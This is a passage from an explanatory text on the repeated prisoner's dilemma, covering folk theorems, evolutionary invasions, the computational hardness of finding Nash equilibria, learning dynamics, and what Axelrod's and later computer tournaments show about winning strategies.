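| 0.75 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 11.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |

Permanent retaliation therefore supports cooperation in shorter relationships than tit for tat does, but a single accidental defection ends the cooperation for good. Two tit-for-tat players lose less after an accident, because they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points a round.

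They would do better still to overlook the accident. At δ = 0.9, a player whose tit-for-tat partner has slipped once earns 26.3 points from then on by retaliating and 30 by overlooking the slip. So neither player would want to carry out the threat that keeps them cooperating. Game theorists call an equilibrium *subgame perfect* if the players' strategies remain best replies after every possible history, including those in which somebody has defected. Two permanent retaliators meet this standard when δ is at least 1/2, because defecting is the best reply to someone who will defect for ever.

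The calculation for permanent retaliation also applies to groups. In the public goods game with four players, endowments of 10 and a multiplier of 2, suppose everyone stops giving for good as soon as anyone free-rides. A free-rider then gets 25 units once and 10 a round afterwards, instead of 20 every round. Giving is a best reply if δ is at least (25 − 20)/(25 − 10), or 1/3. With *n* players and a multiplier of *m*, the threshold is (*n* − *m*)/[*m*(*n* − 1)], which is always below 1/*m*. For a hundred players and a multiplier of 2, it is about 0.495. In practice, cooperation is harder to sustain in large groups, since somebody has to notice one free-rider among a hundred, and the punishment also falls on the other 99.

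Cooperation breaks down if everybody knows which round is the last and reasons the game through. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both players defect in it. Their choices in the second-to-last round therefore cannot affect the last, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Yet the pair who played Flood and Dresher's hundred rounds cooperated in most of them. Limited reasoning can make such cooperation an equilibrium. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, cite work from the 1980s and 1990s that found cooperative equilibria in games of fixed length between players with limited computing resources. For instance, a player who cannot count to a hundred cannot plan to defect in round 100.

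### Almost any outcome can be an equilibrium

Permanent retaliation can support much more than steady cooperation. The *folk theorem* shows that almost any pattern of average payoffs can come from a Nash equilibrium if δ is high enough. The players must be able to produce those payoffs by mixing the outcomes of a single round, and each must get more than their *minimax* payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold them to.

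In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1, because a player who always defects gets at least that much. One player's average can therefore be anything between 1 and about 4.3 points a round. In the proof, the players follow a sequence of moves that produces the chosen averages. If anyone departs from it, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff from then on.

Some of these equilibria are very unfair. Suppose the row player cooperates in every round and the column player defects in every second round, so the row player averages 1.5 points a round and the column player averages 4. If either player departs from this pattern, both defect permanently. Defecting is most tempting for the row player in a round when both are due to cooperate. At δ = 0.9, defecting then is worth 5 points immediately and 9 from later rounds, for a total of 14, while keeping to the pattern is worth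 15.8. The pattern is an equilibrium for any δ above about 0.84.

Constant defection is an equilibrium at every δ, because the best reply to someone who will defect whatever happens is to defect too. Repetition raises the pair's total in the best equilibrium from 2 points a round to 6, but the total in the worst equilibrium stays at 2. The pair may therefore lose nothing to self-interest, or as much as they lose in the one-shot game.

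This makes the folk theorem a poor guide to what anyone should do. It also gives little help in judging gut reactions, since almost any of them can be part of some equilibrium. The impulse to cooperate whatever happens is an exception, because the best reply to it is to defect in every round, and cooperating is not a best reply to constant defection.

### Takeover by small steps

Evolution might narrow the choice. Suppose players in a large population meet at random, and strategies that earn more become more common. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once nearly everyone uses it, any rare alternative earns less. If an alternative does as well against the common strategy, it must do worse against itself than the common strategy does against it. Defection is evolutionarily stable in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, since a lone cooperator gets nothing while defectors who meet each other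 get 1 point each.

In 1987, Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that in the repeated game no pure strategy, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance, is evolutionarily stable if players are likely enough to meet again. When everyone uses the same strategy, most of the situations it covers never come up, so a variant that differs only in those situations earns as much as the original. The variant can spread by luck, and it may react quite differently to a newcomer.

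Tit for tat shows how this can let defectors take over. At δ = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each. An unconditional cooperator among them also earns 30, because nobody defects, so the share of unconditional cooperators can drift upwards without lowering anyone's score. A defector earns 14 points against a tit-for-tat player, too few to invade a population that all plays tit for tat, but 50 against an unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than four-ninths of the population, a rare defector earns more than 30 on average, and defection spreads.

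The same thing can happen in the other direction. In a population of constant defectors, a player who defects in the first round and then copies the other player earns 10 points, the same as everyone else. A tit-for-tat newcomer earns 23.7 points against each player of this kind and 9 against each constant defector, so it does better than the defectors if more than about 7% of the population play this way.

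Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen call such routes indirect invasions. In *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2018), they conclude that every strategy is vulnerable to indirect invasion if δ is high enough. A strategy that dominates a computer simulation may therefore be displaced if the simulation runs for longer or allows more kinds of mutant. Some strategies are still much harder to displace than others, so some can be more common over time.

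The result depends on players never making mistakes. If they occasionally do the opposite of what they intended, every situation eventually comes up, and a variant that handles one badly does worse. Boyd showed in 1989 that some strategies can then be evolutionarily stable. But constant defection is one of them, so we still can't tell which strategy to expect.

### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

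The equilibria so far were simple enough to work out by hand, but a game in which each player has thousands of strategies needs a general method. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can choose at random among their strategies. His proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that an equilibrium exists, but it doesn't give a quick way to find one.

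Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For two-player games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, efficient methods have existed since 1979. Many researchers hoped for one that would work for all two-player games.

Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game is *complete* for PPAD, a class of problems Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1991. This helps explain why nobody had found a fast method. A PPAD problem can be pictured as a building in which every room has at most one way in and at most one way out. Starting in a room with a way out but no way in, you have to find another room where a chain of rooms begins or ends. Such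 a room must exist because the building is finite and the chain from the first room cannot loop back, since the first room has no way in and every later room's only way in is already used.

Following the chain would eventually find such a room. But if each room has a number 100 binary digits long, there can be about 10³⁰ rooms, even though a short computer program can work out which room comes next. PPAD consists of the problems that one can efficiently translate into a search like this. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if one can efficiently translate every other PPAD problem into it.

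An efficient method for finding equilibria would therefore solve every other PPAD problem efficiently, including the search for certain fixed points. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou had already proved PPAD-completeness for games with four players, and others soon extended the result to three. The two-player result surprised people because two-player games had looked easier. If the payoffs are ordinary fractions, a two-player game always has an equilibrium whose probabilities are also fractions, but a three-player game may not.

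A proof that a problem is PPAD-complete shows how hard it is relative to other problems. Nobody has proved that PPAD problems are slow to solve. They could all be solved quickly if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Whether P equals NP is still an open question, as Lance Fortnow noted in November in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

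Cryptography also provides evidence that PPAD problems are hard. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Bitansky, Choudhuri and colleagues, which bases the hardness of PPAD on two problems that cryptographers believe are hard. One is solving linear equations that contain small random errors.

Even if PPAD problems are hard, most games that people play might be easy. The theorem concerns the worst case as the number of strategies grows. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma can be solved with four comparisons, and Chen and colleagues cite an efficient method for two-player games with random payoffs. They also proved that some games stay hard when every payoff is changed slightly at random, unless PPAD problems have efficient solutions that use randomness, so the hard cases are not just rare combinations of payoffs.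 The result is therefore a reason to doubt that players will work out an equilibrium in every game, but not a reason to think that ordinary social dilemmas are too complicated for people.

### Repeated games with three or more players

Repeating a two-player game makes an equilibrium easier to find, as one might expect given how many equilibria the folk theorem provides. Michael Littman and Peter Stone published an efficient method in 2005. It builds on the threats in the folk theorem, and computers can quickly find the best way to punish a single opponent.

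In 2010, Christian Borgs and co-authors proved that the advantage disappears with three or more players. They showed how to add one player to any one-shot game so that an approximate equilibrium of the new game, played repeatedly, yields an approximate equilibrium of the original. Finding equilibria of repeated games with three or more players is therefore at least as hard as any problem in PPAD.

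Punishment is more complicated with three players because two of them may have to coordinate against the third. Suppose a player tries to get through one of two gates, and two guards can block a gate only if both stand at it. If each guard picks a gate by tossing a separate coin, they block any given gate a quarter of the time, and the player gets through with probability 3/4. If both guards follow the same coin toss, the probability drops to 1/2. But they must keep the result secret from the player, who sees every move they make.

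Halpern and colleagues accept this proof but dispute the conclusion. They argue that the speed of finding an equilibrium matters partly because real players have limited computing power, and that the same limit should then apply to players who might break the agreement. They also let players remember the results of their earlier calculations. With these changes, they found a polynomial-time method for computing approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by switching strategies.

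The equilibrium starts with a fixed sequence of moves. If a player departs from it, the others use public-key encryption to exchange a secret number, encoding the messages in their moves. They feed that number into a program that generates random-looking moves, which they use to punish the offender together. The offender sees every message but cannot decode any of them in a reasonable time. A more elaborate version limits how long the punishment lasts, so that the others are willing to carry it out, and changes the encryption keys regularly.

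This is a good answer to the claim that computers cannot feasibly find equilibria of repeated games. It is less helpful for explaining how people behave, since neighbours do not use encrypted messages to punish free-riders. Most social dilemmas do not require such methods. In the public goods game, each player can punish the others by keeping their own money, without coordinating in secret.

### Rough equilibria, good equilibria and a refuted assumption

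Players may not need an exact equilibrium. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a pair of strategies is an ε-*approximate* equilibrium when neither player can gain more than ε by switching. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the best polynomial-time method for two players achieves an ε of about 0.31. This is a loose standard. For comparison, a player in the prisoner's dilemma can gain 2 points out of a possible 5 by abandoning mutual cooperation, which makes mutual cooperation a 0.4-approximate equilibrium.

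A slower method works for any fixed ε. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta proved in 2003 that a two-player game with *n* strategies per player always has an approximate equilibrium in which each player uses only about log *n*/ε² of them. A computer can find one by trying all such small mixtures. The number of steps is *quasi-polynomial*, growing roughly like *n* to the power log *n*. With 1,000 strategies, *n* to the power of its base-2 logarithm is about 10³⁰, compared with a billion for *n*³.

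Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, for some small fixed ε, no method can be much faster than this if "ETH for PPAD" is true. ETH for PPAD is the assumption that finding the end of a chain of rooms takes a number of steps close to exponential in the length of the program describing the building.

A separate problem is to find an approximate equilibrium that is also good for the group, meaning that its total payoff is close to the best that any equilibrium offers. Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein (2015) proved that this too takes quasi-polynomial time, but their proof assumed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which turned out to be false in October 2026.

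The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that gives a list of conditions, each involving up to three true-or-false variables, and asks whether any assignment satisfies them all. With *n* variables there are 2*ⁿ* assignments to try. According to ETH, every method needs at least 2*ᶜⁿ* steps for some fixed *c* above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an OpenAI algorithm that needs fewer steps, with an exponent proportional to *n* · log log *n*/√(log *n*), which eventually drops below any fixed fraction of *n*. Anthropic separately proved the same conclusion in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

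As Fortnow points out there, the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein's result assumed ETH, but most of it follows from a weaker assumption. They showed that a polynomial-time method for finding good equilibria would solve 3-SAT in roughly 2^√*n* steps. The new algorithms are much slower than that. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no method solves 3-SAT in 2 to the power *n*^(1 − ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero. A method that took 2^√*n* steps would violate that hypothesis, so if the hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time method can find good equilibria in every game.

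There is no practical effect. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the OpenAI algorithm tries every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

ETH for PPAD is a separate assumption that has not been refuted so far. Deng and colleagues explain that the new algorithms do not directly contradict it, because its original wording allows for savings of about the size that the algorithms achieve. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) and *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) still use it. The second paper shows how the necessary time grows as ε shrinks. That result also assumed "PCP for PPAD", the conjecture that certain PPAD problems stay hard even if a solution may break a small share of the rules. OpenAI has announced a proof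 of this conjecture, though *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) still treats it as a hypothesis.

| Result | What it assumes | Status of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players (Chen and colleagues) | Nothing, though concluding that it is slow assumes PPAD problems are slow | Open |
| Repeated games with three or more players are at least as hard (Borgs and co-authors) | The same, with no limit on the players' computing power | Open |
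| Approximate equilibria of repeated games are quick to find (Halpern and colleagues) | Secure public-key encryption and players with limited computing power | Unproved, but in everyday use |
| Equilibria with a small fixed error take quasi-polynomial time (Rubinstein) | ETH for PPAD | Open |
| Good equilibria take quasi-polynomial time (Braverman, Ko and Weinstein) | ETH | False, but the Satisfiability Hypothesis would still rule out polynomial time |

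### Whether players can learn their way there

Players who cannot calculate an equilibrium might still reach one by trial and error. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, describe this as a common reply among economists to the results on computation. This reply works only if there is a learning rule, or a rule for adjusting strategies based on experience, that leads to an equilibrium in every game from every starting point, with each adjustment quick to compute. Nobody has found such a rule in seven decades of searching.

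Many natural rules for adjusting play cycle. Suppose two people playing rock-paper-scissors always switch to whatever would have beaten the other's last move. If both start with rock, both move to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. They never settle on the equilibrium, which is to choose each move at random a third of the time. The rule Nash used to prove that equilibria exist can also cycle.

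An earlier theorem went further by giving a two-player game, with three strategies per player, in which no learning rule leads from every starting point to exactly the game's equilibria. But the game depends on exact ties between payoffs, which almost any small change to the numbers would remove. Biggar and colleagues show that suitable rules always exist for games without such ties. The simplest rule moves the players straight towards one equilibrium chosen in advance, slowing down near any other equilibrium on the way. This rule requires an equilibrium that is already known, so it does not save the work of finding one.

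Biggar and colleagues describe three families of learning rules that always reach equilibrium, and prove that an efficient rule in any of them would have consequences that most computer scientists think unlikely. For the simplest family, it would mean that every PPAD problem has an efficient solution. They conjecture that the same holds for every learning rule that always reaches equilibrium, but show that a large class of standard arguments is unlikely to be enough to prove it. Part of the difficulty is that a rule with quick individual steps might still need an exponential number of them.

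Learning does lead to equilibrium in some kinds of game, including those with two players who each have two strategies. It also does so in *potential games*, in which one overall quantity improves whenever any player improves their own payoff. The traffic examples are potential games, so drivers who keep switching to quicker routes one at a time will end up at the equilibrium, even the bad one created by Braess's extra road. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, players who learn from their payoffs should learn to defect.

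Whether players should learn this in the repeated game depends on how they judge their results. Many learning rules aim to keep *regret* low, where regret is how much better a player would have done with the best alternative. The standard version compares the player's results with those of always playing the best single action, and assumes that the other players would have made the same moves. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that players who minimise this kind of regret in the repeated prisoner's dilemma end up in mutual defection.

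Two tit-for-tat players who meet for 100 rounds, for example, earn 300 points each. Standard regret treats the other player's 100 cooperative moves as fixed. Constant defection would then have earned 500, so the regret is 200. But the other player would have retaliated, so constant defection would have earned only 104. The best plan was to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which would have earned 302. Regret that accounts for the other player's reactions is therefore only 2.

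Liu and colleagues propose a measure of regret that allows for such reactions, but they prove that no method can keep it low against every possible opponent. For example, one opponent might cooperate for ever if the player's first move is to cooperate, and otherwise defect for ever, while another does the reverse. A player who makes the right first move can then earn 5 points a round by defecting, while one who makes the wrong move can never again earn more than 1 a round. The player can't know in advance which opponent they face, so any rule for choosing the first move, including tossing a coin, must be wrong at least half the time against one of the two.

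No strategy, even one that learns, can therefore be best against every opponent. Liu and colleagues get positive results by limiting how much players' behaviour can depend on the distant past, so that a bad start has no permanent effect. They give methods that keep the new kind of regret low under further conditions, such as opponents changing their strategies slowly. If all the players use suitable methods, they can learn certain subgame-perfect equilibria of the repeated game. In experiments with the stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation is a risky equilibrium, the methods led to more cooperation and higher payoffs.

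## What computer tournaments show about the best strategy

Even if no strategy is best against every opponent, some may do better on average against a particular set of opponents. Researchers can measure this by writing each strategy as a computer program and having the programs play each other. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the first famous contest of this kind in 1979, hoping to learn how people should play the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

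### Axelrod's two contests

Axelrod asked researchers who had written about the prisoner's dilemma to send in programs. He received fourteen and added one that chose its moves at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The program with the most points over all its matches would win. Two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each from a match, and two that always defected would get 200 each.

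Tit for tat won with an average of 504 points a match, according to the scores reprinted in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015). It was the shortest program, and the psychologist Anatol Rapoport (not Amnon Rapoport, the 2015 paper's first author) submitted it. Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was not the first to defect. The eight highest scorers were all nice, and they got about 600 points whenever they played each other. The best of the other programs averaged only 401.

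One of those others, JOSS, played like tit for tat but defected a tenth of the time after the other player had cooperated. *The Prisoner’s Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter, 1983) describes its match with tit for tat. The first surprise defection started a string of alternating retaliations, and a later one turned this into mutual defection for the rest of the match. JOSS got 230 points and tit for tat 225. Tit for tat lost as much from this match as JOSS did, but JOSS had the same trouble with many other opponents. Axelrod thought even the experts had overlooked such echoes of their own defections.

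Axelrod then held a second contest and advertised it in computer hobbyist magazines. Entrants received an analysis of the first one, including the finding that a more patient program, tit for two tats, would have won it. Sixty-two programs came in from six countries, and Axelrod varied the length of the matches so that nobody could plan to defect in the last round. Tit for tat won again. Tit for two tats, which the biologist John Maynard Smith entered, finished 24th. Axelrod thought some entrants had learned from the first contest to be forgiving, and others to take advantage of forgiving players. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, but only one of the bottom fifteen was.

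Axelrod concluded that a good strategy is nice, retaliates promptly, and forgives once the other player cooperates again. It should also be clear enough that the other player can see that exploiting it brings no benefit. He advised players not to envy a partner who scores higher. Tit for tat meets all these conditions with very little thought, since the player only has to remember the partner's last move. Hofstadter compares it to a knee-jerk reflex and suggests that even bacteria could play it. Against entrants like those in Axelrod's tournaments, a quick reaction can score higher than elaborate calculation.

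### Winning without beating anyone

Tit for tat can never get more points than its opponent in a match. In this six-round example, the opponent defects twice.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat's move | C | C | C | D | C | C | |
| Opponent's move | C | C | D | C | C | D | |
| Tit for tat's points | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 14 |
| Opponent's points | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 19 |

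Tit for tat copies each of its opponent's defections in the next round, so it can't copy one made in the last round. It therefore defects either as many times as its opponent or one time fewer. A player who defects while the other cooperates gains 5 points on the other, so tit for tat either ties a match or loses it by 5 points, however long the match lasts.

Tit for tat can still win a tournament, because its opponents do worse against each other. Suppose there are four players, and each pair plays ten rounds: tit for tat, a permanent retaliator, a copier that starts by defecting, and a constant defector. The table shows the points each row player gets.

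| | Against tit for tat | Against the retaliator | Against the copier | Against the defector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | – | 30 | 25 | 9 | 64 |
| Permanent retaliator | 30 | – | 13 | 9 | 52 |
| Copier who starts by defecting | 25 | 13 | – | 10 | 48 |
| Constant defector | 14 | 14 | 10 | – | 38 |

Tit for tat comes first with two ties and a loss. The constant defector comes last, although it beats two of its three opponents and ties the third. But if two unconditional cooperators replace the retaliator and the copier, the defector gets 114 points and tit for tat only 69.

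### How much depended on the entrants

Rapoport and colleagues tried other ways of choosing a winner from the first contest. Tit for tat comes last when programs are ranked by matches won, but this matters little to a player who only wants points. The researchers also divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent the winner of each group to a final. Tit for tat won 11% of these tournaments, while an entry by Tideman and Chieruzzi won 30%. The difference in performance was smaller than these percentages suggest, because nice programs won nearly all the finals and their scores against each other differed by only a few points in 600.

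A more serious problem is that a single entry decided the original result. Axelrod called two of the lower-ranked programs "kingmakers" because the results against them largely settled the order of the nice programs. Against one of them, Graaskamp's, tit for tat scored 597 points and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program only 310. Without Graaskamp's program, tit for tat would have finished behind Tideman and Chieruzzi's, with an average of 498 points to 514.

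Tit for tat's second victory was more secure. Axelrod gave extra weight to each of six types of entrant in turn, and tit for tat came first in five of these replays and second in the other. He also simulated a population in which programs with higher scores became more common. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, spread for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. It died out after those programs disappeared, while tit for tat was still increasing its lead after 1,000 generations. But none of these tests introduced new strategies, so they could not show the slow takeovers that theorists have since proved possible.

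In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the surviving code to run again and repeated the second contest 25,000 times. The results varied because some programs make random choices. Tit for tat won about 63% of the repeats, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which originally finished third, won 31%.

Knight and colleagues then added as many as four strategies to the field, drawn from 209 others, in every possible combination. Tit for tat still won between 61% and 85% of the time, depending on how many they added. But the original entrants made up most of these fields, and they suited tit for tat unusually well. They cooperated in 75% of their moves, and many of their designers, knowing that tit for tat had won the first contest, had built them to cooperate with it. When all 272 strategies played together, Borufsen's program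 did best of the original entries, in sixteenth place, and tit for tat finished below it.

### When players make mistakes

Axelrod's programs never cooperated or defected by accident. In the next example, two tit-for-tat players meet, and player A defects by accident in round 3.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | C | C | D (slip) | C | D | C | D | C |
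| Player B | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | D |

The alternation lasts until someone makes another mistake. An accidental defection leads both to defect in every round, while an accidental cooperation returns them to cooperating. In a long enough match, they spend a quarter of the time in each of the four possible outcomes, so each averages 2.25 points a round, the same as if both chose by tossing coins. Rarer mistakes delay this decline but do not change the long-run average.

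*Generous tit for tat* deals with the problem by sometimes cooperating after the other player defects. A common version forgives a third of the time, so two such players return to cooperation after two retaliations on average. Forgiving more often would make exploitation profitable. If a player forgives with probability *q*, someone who defects every second round gets 5 points when defecting and 3*q* on average when cooperating. This beats steady cooperation if *q* is above one-third.

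Another successor, *win-stay, lose-shift*, repeats its last move if it got 3 or 5 points and switches if it got 0 or 1. If one of two such players defects by accident, that player gets 5 points and defects again, while the other gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 point and switch back to cooperation, so they recover in two rounds. The strategy does badly against a constant defector, because it alternates between cooperating for 0 points and defecting for 1. The defector averages 3 points a round, as much as it would get from mutual cooperation.

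When Knight and colleagues gave every move in Axelrod's second contest a 1% chance of going wrong, cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and the ranking changed considerably. Tit for tat lost first place and finished behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth. Borufsen's program has special rules for escaping both mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Knight and colleagues point out that this is slightly unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would have prepared for mistakes if the rules had included them.

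### Colluders and extortioners

An anniversary contest in 2004 let people enter more than one program, and a team from the University of Southampton entered 60. Glynatsi and Knight (2020) explain in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* that these programs could recognise each other and worked together to raise one member's score. Three of them took the top three places among 233 programs, or 223 by Rapoport and colleagues' count.

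A program can help a teammate by cooperating while the teammate defects, which raises the teammate's score but lowers the pair's total. The team won because only its best programs had to rank highly. A person choosing a strategy for their own benefit would not choose the helpers' strategy.

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that fix a linear relationship between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. These *zero-determinant* strategies look only at the previous round and have a set probability of cooperating after each of its four possible outcomes. One of them, EXTORT-2, can work as follows:

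| Previous round | Chance that EXTORT-2 cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 8/9 |
| Only the opponent defected | 1/2 |
| Only EXTORT-2 defected | 1/3 |
| Both defected | 0 |

*A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Prentner, 2020) gives the extortioner's average score over a long match as twice the opponent's minus 1. Mutual defection would bring each player 1 point a round, so the extortioner takes two-thirds of whatever the two earn beyond that. The opponent can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's by twice as much. It does best by always cooperating, which earns it 2.25 points a round and the extortioner 3.5.

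ZDGTFT-2, a related but generous strategy, ensures that its own average score is twice the opponent's minus 3. If the opponent averages 2.5 points, half a point below the 3 for mutual cooperation, ZDGTFT-2 averages 2, a full point below. The table below gives the long-run average scores per round against four opponents, with the zero-determinant player's score first.

| Opponent | EXTORT-2 | ZDGTFT-2 |
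|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3.5, 2.25 | 3, 3 |
| Constant defector | 1, 1 | 0.78, 1.89 |
| Tit for tat | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| A copy of itself | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

The extortioner, EXTORT-2, only does well against players who put up with it. It forces its average score per round to be twice its opponent's minus 1. Tit for tat always ends a match within 5 points of its opponent, so in a long match between the two, their averages must be almost equal, which means both are close to 1. In a small tournament that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin held in 2012, EXTORT-2 won most of its matches but had a poor total, and the generous version of the strategy came first.

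Zero-determinant strategies have had less success in larger tournaments. When Knight and colleagues added Stewart and Plotkin's entrants to Axelrod's second contest, the generous version came first again, but the others were scattered through the ranking. Glynatsi and Knight report that no zero-determinant strategy reached the top places in a tournament with more than 200 strategies. Controlling how its score relates to its opponent's therefore helps a strategy little if both scores are low.

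### Tens of thousands of tournaments

Most tournaments test a few strategies under one set of rules. Glynatsi and Knight varied both, using 195 strategies from a public software library. For each trial, they picked between 3 and 195 strategies at random and ran four types of tournament with them. In the standard type, every match lasted the same number of rounds, up to 200. The second type added a chance that each move would go wrong, the third gave each match a chance of ending after every round, and the fourth did both. The results cover 45,686 tournaments.

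A *normalised rank*, which is 0 for the winner and 1 for the player in last place, allows comparison between fields of different sizes. Tit for tat had a median of 0.34 in standard tournaments, so it typically finished behind about a third of the field. Ten of the top fifteen strategies came from *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017), which used computers to tune strategies against more than 170 opponents. The highest-ranked had a median of 0.007. Those opponents came from the same library as the tournament players, so the strategies had in effect been trained against the players they would meet.

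The other types of tournament had different winners, partly because of how Glynatsi and Knight chose the settings. In tournaments where matches ended at random, the chance of ending after each round could be anything from 0 to 1, so it was above one half in about half of them. Even permanent retaliation cannot make cooperation worthwhile in matches that short. Defecting strategies took most of the top places, and constant defection came second. In the noisy tournaments, the chance of a mistake also ranged from 0 to 1. The leading strategies there ranked highest because of their results when that chance was above one half, where players mostly do the opposite of what they intend.

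The published version, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024), therefore focuses on tournaments in which neither chance exceeds 0.1. This leaves about 1,150 tournaments with noise, 1,140 with random endings and 117 with both. The table gives the top strategy for each type of tournament, with its median rank in brackets.

| Tournament type | All settings | Each chance at most 0.1 |
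|---|---|---|
| Standard | Evolved HMM 5, trained (0.007) | The same |
| Noisy | Grumpy, which follows the balance of past cooperation and defection (0.140) | DBS, designed for noise (0.000) |
| Random ending | Fortress4, mostly defects (0.013) | Evolved FSM 16, trained (0.000) |
| Noisy with random ending | Alternator, switches every round (0.304) | Raider, trained (0.022) |

Defection therefore wins when matches are likely to end very soon, but not when they last ten rounds or more on average. With the restriction, tit for tat now does best in tournaments with random endings. The published text reports 11,400 trials and 45,600 tournaments, slightly fewer than the earlier version, but the data set still has 45,686 tournaments. No strategy did well in every type of tournament in either version.

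Glynatsi and colleagues revise Axelrod's advice. They agree that players should reciprocate, and that being nice helps when matches are long and free of mistakes. But they find that successful strategies are often complicated and a little envious. The trained strategies cooperate with strong opponents and exploit weak ones. Generosity is more valuable when there are mistakes, and quick retaliation is more valuable when matches are short.

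In most types of tournament, the winner also cooperated about as often as the average entrant. This may partly explain tit for tat's early success, since that strategy automatically cooperates about as often as each opponent does. The finding is hard to use as advice, though, because it describes winners after the event. Someone who cooperated at random at the average rate would match the winners' frequency but give nobody a reason to cooperate.

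### Populations that learn or evolve

The players in these tournaments keep the same strategy whatever happens. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) studies players who adjust their strategies as they go. Each can give up 1 point so that the other gets 2, so each gains 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. The players start with random strategies that respond to the previous round. A selfish learner tries small changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its own score against the other player's current strategy.

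Only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended up cooperating, and the great majority ended in mutual defection. Constant defection is an equilibrium, so selfish learners that reach it stay there.

The result changed when one of the two learners used a different rule, which tries to raise the pair's total score when the two scores are nearly equal and to reduce the difference when they are not. If both players are defecting, their scores are equal, so the fair-minded learner begins to cooperate occasionally, which lowers its own score. As the scores drift apart, it becomes more selective and cooperates mainly in response to cooperation. The selfish learner can then score higher by cooperating too, and most pairs ended up cooperating. One fair-minded player can therefore be enough for both to do well, even if the other is selfish.

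McAvoy and colleagues also made the learning rules compete. Selfish learning was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma and most other standard games if players changed their learning rules much more slowly than their strategies. If both changed at a similar pace, selfish learning had the advantage, presumably because the fair-minded learner does worse early on and benefits only later. The model also makes learning easy for both kinds of learner, because they can work out exactly how a new strategy would do against their partner without trying it.

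In larger groups, a mixture of strategies can do better than any single one. In public goods experiments, about a tenth of people give more as others give more, but start to cut back once the others give more than about half of what they could. In *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026) simulated the evolution of these partial exploiters alongside unconditional cooperators, constant defectors, and conditional cooperators who match what others give. Each population had 250 groups and started with only defectors. The public good was step-like, as in a hunt that fails unless enough people take part.

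| Group size | Most common strategy | Level of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Conditional cooperation (96%) | High |
| 12 | Partial exploitation (56%), with 23% unconditional cooperators | 56% |
| 16 | Constant defection (49%) | 5% |

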